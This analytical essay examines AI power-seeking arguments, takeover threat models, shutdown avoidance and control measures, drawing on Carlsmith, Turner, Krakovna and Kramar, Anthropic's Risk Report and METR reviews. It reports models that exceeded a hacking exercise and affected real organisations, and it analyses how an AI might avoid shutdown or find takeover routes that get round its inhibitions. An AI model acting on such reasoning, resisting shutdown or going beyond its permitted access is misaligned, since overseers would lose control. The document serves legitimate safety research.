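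Thorstad answers that such failures mostly involve simple systems, and that language models understand human values much better. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a model will do when it has tools and a task to finish. The newer models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 could presumably also have explained why that was wrong.

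The claim about degree is harder to defend in general. With independent uniform rewards, going from ten options to a thousand adds only 0.09 to the situation score, which seems too little to motivate taking over the world. But if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, every extra factory raises the reward, and the value doesn't level off in this way. A small gain can also be enough to motivate a takeover that has almost no downside for the agent, a possibility that Carlsmith's later essay discusses.

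### When power can't rank the options

Tarsney asks how much of instrumental convergence holds if we assume almost nothing about an agent's goal. He considers agents that maximise expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. Their goals are random, which means every reshuffling of the utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, every pattern of utilities is possible, and the agents are almost never indifferent between all the outcomes.

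He proves that part of the original idea still holds. Suppose one position lets an agent bring about everything that another does, including every gamble, and something more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the position that allows more. Survival usually fits this description, since an agent that is still running can choose to do nothing and get whatever it would have got by shutting down. If the position that allows more also lets the agent shift the probabilities at least slightly in every direction from anything the other allows, a random agent is almost certain to choose it.

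Real choices rarely look like this, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can reliably predict what random agents will choose. His proof uses two kinds of power, illustrated here with four outcomes. An agent with a *veto* removes one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. An agent with a *boost* raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the others get 1/6 each. The last column shows absolute power, the ability to choose any outcome outright.

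| Goal | Veto | Boost | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average for independent uniform rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An agent that is easy to please, disliking only one of the four outcomes, wants the veto so that it can avoid that outcome. An agent that is hard to please, liking only one, wants the boost. The disliked or liked outcome could be any of the four, so being impartial between outcomes doesn't determine whether an agent wants the veto or the boost.

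POWER is still well-defined, because it ranks every pair of positions once someone has chosen a goal distribution. In this case, independent uniform rewards give a tie, and exactly half of the goals favour each position. Tarsney shows that the ranking can reverse under another equally impartial distribution. Anyone who uses POWER to predict behaviour therefore needs to know something about the goals that training produces, such as whether they are easy to satisfy.

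The exception is absolute power. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, whatever its goal, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So his negative result matters less if future systems have a good chance of gaining such power, and more if they live in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything similar and seeking power is risky.

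The chance of success is therefore crucial. Suppose an agent with the boost can gamble on gaining absolute power, and ends up with 0 if it fails. The hard-to-please agent should gamble if its chance of success is above 50%, while the easy-to-please agent needs more than 83%. If the easy-to-please agent has the veto instead, it already gets everything it wants and has no reason to gamble. We can't get the chance of success from the table, because it depends on who is trying to gain power and who is in the way.

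### Taking over easily, by many routes

In a later essay, Carlsmith explains why older writing on AI risk could move so quickly from "power is useful" to "the system will take over". Much of it assumed a superintelligent system with what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith assumes something slightly stronger, that the system can take over extremely easily and in many different ways.

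Most of the terms in the employee's calculation then stop mattering. Failure is very unlikely, so the system needn't worry about it. Its inhibitions needn't stop it either, because with so many routes available it can probably find one it doesn't object to. The remaining question is whether it would prefer having taken over to its best alternative, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence might be enough for that. Without the assumption, one has to work through the system's options and motives in detail, which Carlsmith thinks the classic writing tended to neglect.

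"Easily" is a claim about both the agent and its situation. The agent has to be able to find a successful policy and carry it out. If "easily" meant only that some policy would succeed, any program with an internet connection might qualify, since some sequence of messages would probably fully achieve its goals. The situation matters too, because the task would be much harder for the same agent in a world with better computer security.

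The number of routes also depends on both the situation and the agent. Suppose the system's inhibitions have an independent 80% chance of ruling out each route. The chance that at least one route is acceptable is then 36% with two routes and almost 100% with fifty. The system has fifty routes to choose from only if the world leaves them open and the system can find them. If people have closed all but two, or the system can think of only two, the chance is 36%.

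Assuming independence makes this example too favourable to the system, because a single aversion to deceiving people might rule out forty of the fifty routes at once. Defenders of the classic argument reply that a sufficiently clever system will find a plan that achieves what deception would, but doesn't count as deception by the system's own standards. That is possible, but it is again a claim about what the system can find and how precisely its training has shaped its inhibitions.

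Carlsmith considers it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI progress were extremely fast. Many slightly weaker systems would already exist when it arrived, and developers could have used them to improve security and to monitor their successor. The agent might therefore be contained in that world even if it could dominate today's.

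Carlsmith himself points out a drawback of this reply. If people depend on other powerful AI systems to hold one system in check, they are vulnerable to all of them seeking power, together or separately. He expects that, by default, humanity will keep control only if its AI systems don't choose to seek power, or if active efforts to restrict their options succeed. So even if the critics are right that no single system will be able to take over easily, the joint score that matters may be that of a group of systems.

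Carlsmith divides precautions into *motivation control*, which shapes what a system wants, and *option control*, which shapes what it can do. People use both on each other, for example by teaching children that theft is wrong and locking the door. The classic assumption that takeover is easy makes option control look hopeless, leaving only motivation control. When takeover isn't easy, moderate amounts of each can be enough. In the employee's case, raising the value of her present life from 0.5 to 0.6, or lowering her chance of success, would make theft less attractive without changing her character.

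### A judgement that rested on limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies these distinctions to real systems. It contains separate claims about what Anthropic's models could do covertly, whether they have harmful tendencies known or unknown to Anthropic, and whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It covers use of the models inside the company separately from use by customers.

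Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

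These judgements are consistent, because the chance of a catastrophe of this kind is the chance that a model tries to cause one multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose the chance of success is 1 in 10,000. The risk can't be higher than that, even if the model is certain to try. An assessor who trusts this figure doesn't need to know the model's goals, which is useful because goals are hard to measure.

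However, the figure is a joint score that holds only for a particular model with particular access. Suppose wider access raised the chance of success to 1 in 100. To show that the risk was still no more than 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would need evidence that the model had at most a 1% chance of trying. Jurkovic and colleagues found that sort of evidence inadequate.

Wider access wouldn't always have this effect. In an earlier example, the agent that could compare only two options gained nothing when its options increased from two to nine. Similarly, if today's models fail because they can't carry out a long secret plan, giving them more permissions may change little, but if they fail because someone reviews their code before it runs, removing the review could change a lot. A capability test in the present setting can't distinguish these cases, so testers would have to repeat it in a closed environment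 with the new permissions.

Access can also change without anyone intending it. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched for runs in which its models might have had internet access, and its first search missed a set of them. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further incidents as serious as the four the company already knew about. That is reassuring about the past, but for a time Anthropic's list of what its models could reach was wrong, so any estimate that relied on it was wrong too.

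Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 did a hacking exercise with deliberate internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It could hardly have done so without internet access, whatever its tendencies. The result shows that a change of access can make a harmless tendency harmful, but it doesn't show that the model wanted power.

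Wider deployment can increase risk even if each copy of a model has the same access as before. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have an almost 10% chance of at least one success. Attempts by copies of one model wouldn't really be independent, though. If they all fail for the same reason, more copies add little risk, but copies that can cooperate might manage something that no single copy could. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from this kind of deployment, covering agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

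A defender of the low estimate could fairly reply that it was never meant to cover other models or other kinds of access, and that a developer can reassess the risk before each change. This defense holds only if the assessments would detect a rise in risk early enough, and Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that the report's methods would. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time with access to much more of Anthropic's private data. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

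## Where one score is taken for the other

A low risk estimate can be right for a model with one kind of access and wrong for the same model with more access. Several well-known arguments are flawed in a similar way, because they base a conclusion about one thing on a measurement of another. Their conclusions may still be true, and a weaker version of each argument holds.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person ever?

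In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it was "the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains". The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had "basically defined intelligence as power", and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

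Patel conceded too much. Stalin got much of what he wanted from one position, at the head of a state whose army and police obeyed him. His success is at best a score of him and that position together, and the argument no longer includes the words "across a wide range of domains".

Some invented figures show the problem. They give what two people would achieve, averaged over many goals, in each of two positions.

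| | Head of government | Ordinary job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Physicist | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

We only see the ruler in office and the physicist in an ordinary job, so we compare the ruler's 0.80 with the physicist's 0.50. If they swapped places, the ruler would score 0.30 and the physicist 0.70. The ruler is better at ruling, but the physicist has the higher average across the two positions.

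Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the mistake because it tests every agent in the same environments with the same weights, and the starting position is part of the environment. An environment where the agent starts as ruler of the Soviet Union would add one term to every agent's score, including the physicist's. That term would have a tiny weight, because describing a country takes many bits.

Stalin wasn't born in office. He was a shoemaker's son who outmanoeuvred his rivals, which is surely evidence of some ability. Intelligence can be a strong cause of power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Suppose 10,000 people compete for an office, 100 of them are exceptionally able, and each of those is ten times as likely to win as any of the others. The winner will be exceptional only about 9% of the time, because the others outnumber the exceptional 99 to 1. So even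 if intelligence helps a lot, we should expect to see something like Patel's observation that physicists don't run the world.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), which responds to Patel in passing, calls intelligence necessary but not sufficient for power. It adds that powerful people get around their limits by hiring physicists. In this report, the hired physicists count as part of the powerful person's situation. An AI system could do the same by hiring people or other AI systems, if it had money and permission to spend it.

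Patel's main point doesn't depend on the definition. He thinks AI systems are getting smarter through training on valuable tasks such as coding, and that this sort of skill isn't closely tied to power. In his view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

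He also mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Trevithick's ability expanded other people's options rather than his own. AI systems that are good at science could likewise make their owners powerful without gaining any power themselves.

A commenter on Patel's essay replied that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could pursue the same goals together. Such an AI would have different abilities and a different starting position from the physicist, so the physicist's lack of power would be a poor guide to the AI's prospects. But the commenter assumes that developers will build such a combination and give it freedom to act.

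According to the repaired argument, greater ability usually helps an agent get more from its position, but how much more depends on the position. High coding scores therefore don't show that a system could gain power. Finding out would require testing the skills that bring power, from the positions where AI systems are likely to start.

### Does it matter only how much power AI has?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that we should judge what AI will do to the world by its power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than its intelligence. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

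Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as a two-step chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. They say people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, and so concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step. They suggest audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires.

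The distinction between capability and power is sound, and it is close to the one between an agent score and a joint score. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an AI can't overcome many of the limits on its power just by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the system. This doesn't follow, because a limit outside a system can still depend on the system's abilities, just as a lock stops some burglars and not others.

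Suppose a system can choose between two outcomes, and seven more are behind a lock. All nine have independent uniform rewards, trying the lock doesn't reduce the system's reward, and the system can compare all the outcomes it can reach. With the same lock, its score is 0.669 if it has a 1% chance of opening it, 0.783 if it has a 50% chance, and 0.9 if it is certain to succeed.

People also tend to loosen the limits on systems that perform well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on lesser ones. In that case capability leads to access, and one can't assume that a more capable system will stay in the same position. *AI is not normal technology* argues that people are already giving AI a lot of access. Its main example is the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes.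 Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so the example doesn't refute their essay, but it matters to anyone who uses the essay to conclude that the overall risk is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think it makes little sense to call AI more intelligent than a person who has AI to help them. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the pair. In chess, a person working with a computer could once beat the best computer playing alone, but by about 2013 the person had nothing to add. One can test whether the person contributes by replacing them with a novice and keeping the same AI. If the pair does equally well, its performance comes from the AI, and its score doesn't show who is in control.

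Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can hardly do better than defer to the computer in chess, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, because the remaining errors come mostly from chance. If they are right, people already come close to the best possible result, and a more capable system would have little to gain.

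*AI is not normal technology* expects this prediction to fail. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had already overtaken the median member of the public, and its projection that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. A tie would do little to settle the disagreement, because it would fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's view that humans and AI systems are near the ceiling and the view that AI systems are passing the human level and will keep improving. Later results would be more informative.

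Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the limits can improve too. Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Firms also have reasons to keep control of their products. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. This is encouraging for products whose failures are visible and local, but less so for a failure that does most of its damage the first time it happens. They acknowledge a related exception for a company so large that its mistakes could cause much else to fail along with it.

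A capable system will have little power if it can't get around the limits placed on it, and if people don't remove those limits faster than they can check the results. Under those conditions, controlling access is a good way to reduce risk. But people have to test the conditions again for each new system, because a definition of power can't show whether they hold.

### Are highly intelligent agents optimal?

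Turner and colleagues start from the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power. They "identify optimal policies as a reasonable formalization" of such agents and prove that, in many environments, optimal policies for most goals keep options open and avoid shutdown.

An optimal policy needn't come from an intelligent agent. In the coin-guessing game, a player who always guesses "one" is optimal for fair coins and never learns anything. An intelligent agent can also fall short of optimal. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence but averages only 0.34 on the fair coins, because it doesn't know at first which coins it has. POWER can use optimal policies because it scores situations. Using them to predict what an intelligent agent will do requires the further claim that the agent would find and follow the best policy for its goal.

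An agent that comes very close to the optimum may still behave differently from an optimal one. Suppose an agent can go to shutdown or to any of nine other final states, with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An optimal agent chooses shutdown for 10% of goals. An equally well-informed agent that chooses shutdown whenever its reward is at most 0.1 below the highest available does so for 20% of goals, yet its average reward is 0.904 instead of 0.909. If the agent accepts a gap of up to 0.4, it shuts down for half of all goals and still averages 0.829. A test of how well agents achieve their goals would barely distinguish the optimal agent from the one that accepts a gap of 0.1, although the second shuts down twice as often.

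Turner and colleagues acknowledge the gap, noting that in most real tasks an agent can't see the whole state of the world, and that "learned policies are rarely optimal". They say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they expect the main conclusions to generalise, because reinforcement learning researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. Two later papers try to fill this gap.

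*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that makes decisions according to adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if a fixed reshuffling of the settings turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

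In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. Swapping the values of death and the cherry turns each assignment that favours death into one that favours the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple turns it into one that favours the apple. In general, if n reshufflings each turn settings that favour the smaller set of outcomes into settings that favour the larger set, and no two reshufflings ever produce the same result, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

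The theorem covers agents far from optimal, including one that picks an outcome at random and so survives two times out of three. But even that agent has to be able to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, which takes the ability to drive, unlike turning the steering wheel at random. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change of rewards could retarget it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli expect that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, could be retargeted.

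This brings ability back into the argument in a more useful form than optimality. As training methods improve, they can direct agents towards more outcomes, including ones that require an agent to stay switched on or gain resources. Turner and Tadepalli think that today's agents are safe in this respect because they can't learn such complicated behaviour, not because they would have no reason to avoid shutdown. They also list cases where the results aren't worrying, such as when the AI shares human interests or its decisions aren't retargetable. Developers also choose settings with some care, which the theorem's count of settings doesn't reflect.

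In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) deal with that last problem by considering only goals that fit what the agent did in training. For example, researchers trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

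Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach appeared in training, so swapping their rewards doesn't affect whether a goal fits the training. They take a goal for which shutdown is best and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other many times, so after the swap it prefers to carry on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, or about 91% when n is ten.

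A state counts if the discounted number of visits to it can exceed 1. A state where the agent can stay forever counts if it is at most 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. More patient agents therefore have more reasons to avoid shutdown.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks one at random from those that fit. Some goals may be much easier to learn than others, and if training favours those that accept shutdown, the 91% could be far too high. The proof also requires that the shutdown state be absent from training, so it doesn't cover a system that was switched off in the same way during training. Thorstad makes the related objection that training on a wider range of environments makes a goal less likely to go wrong in new ones.

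Turner and Tadepalli don't assume an optimal agent, but they count all the settings. Krakovna and Kramar restrict the goals, but they still treat the agent as optimal for whichever one it learned. Together, the two papers make it reasonable to expect that a capable system might avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation if its training method could have given it many different goals. How likely this is depends on which goals training favours. Whether the system could prevent its developers from shutting it down is a separate question, and the answer depends on the particular system and its access.

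### From test scores to power, and from limited access to safety

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as an example of how little a test may show, because the exam emphasises knowledge of the law over skills that are harder to measure, such as preparing a legal case. AI has since improved a great deal at paid work, as the Remote Labor Index shows, but doing a job well is still far from having power over the world.

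*AI is not normal technology* moves quickly from an AI that can prove new theorems to one that can take over the earth. It cites new mathematical proofs as evidence that AI can go beyond what people have done. It later describes a scenario in which someone asks an AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, and the AI takes over the earth because it believes this is the best way to solve it. The proofs are good evidence that an AI could solve such a problem, but little evidence about whether it could take over the earth. An AI that can find the proof with the computers it has would even gain a little less from a takeover, because it has less need for more computers.

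The effect of a higher test score depends on the other obstacles the system faces. Suppose a system could take control of a company's payments only if it wrote a working program, got a manager to approve it, and passed a separate security check. An older model has a 50% chance of writing the program, and a newer one has a 95% chance. Both have a 10% chance of getting approval and a 1% chance of passing the check.

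| | With the security check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.05% | 5% |
| Newer model | 0.095% | 9.5% |

The improvement in programming nearly doubles the risk, whereas removing the check multiplies it by a hundred. The older model without the check is therefore far more dangerous than the newer one with it. A forecast based only on programming scores would wrongly rate the newer model as more dangerous.

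The best argument for watching test scores is that they give an early warning. By the time anyone could observe an AI gaining power, it might be too late to act. A model that improves at one skill also tends to improve at others, so one that got better at programming may also have got better at persuading managers and getting past checks. This is a good reason to respond to rising scores, provided the response is to run further tests. A developer could put the new model in a closed copy of the company's systems and see how much power it gains.

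The opposite mistake is to infer from limited access that a system is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making it in their example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They say that a robot that took this too literally might steal them, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. That should catch a system that misbehaves whenever it can, but it may miss one that behaves well only because its limited access gives it nothing to gain by misbehaving.

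Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can test for it throughout a system's use, examine its internal workings, and use other AI systems to help. They also expect systems to gain access in stages, with each stage providing evidence for the next. This is sensible, but the evidence is weakest at the stages where access makes new kinds of misbehaviour worthwhile.

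A model with very little access can also do harm through the people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who uses AI to gather public information and write a persuasive email to trick a company's employee. Each task may look innocent, and the model lacks the information to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one. Only the attacker's own software connects the steps. Restricting the model's access to the company's network wouldn't help much, because the attacker supplies the access. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay whose title makes this point.

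A sound claim about limited access would therefore be specific to the users as well as the model. For example, one might claim that a certain model with certain permissions could do little damage when used by certain people. Extending the claim to other users or wider permissions would require new tests.

### Swapping the situation, then the agent

A reader can check for all of these mistakes by testing whether a claim about an agent still holds when the agent is put in another situation, and whether a claim about a situation still holds when another agent is put in it. If a claim fails its test, it is about the agent and the situation together, and should mention both.

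The claim that Stalin was supremely intelligent is about an agent, so the first change, putting him in a different position, tests it. It would fail if he would have achieved little as an engineer or a shopkeeper. The second change, putting someone else in his position, shows how much he owed to his office, since another ruler with the same army and police might have got nearly as much of what they wanted. Nobody can run this experiment, but part of it sometimes happens when an office passes from one person to the next.

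"This model is harmless" also sounds like a claim about an agent. If it stops being true once the model has internet access, it was a claim about the model without internet access. Substituting a more capable model under the same restrictions then shows whether the restrictions are what prevents harm. If the new model gets past them, they were adequate only for the first one.

The second change can also catch a less obvious mistake. In Turner and colleagues' world with two rare actions, "going right gives more power" is false for the agent that hasn't found those actions, even though it looks like a claim about a situation. A writer should therefore specify which agent the claim is about, unless "power" means POWER.

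A claim that holds after one change may not hold after another. For example, agents that differ in how many options they can compare look equally good when there are only two. The best change to test is the one most likely to disprove the claim, such as a situation with many more options or an agent much better at finding them.
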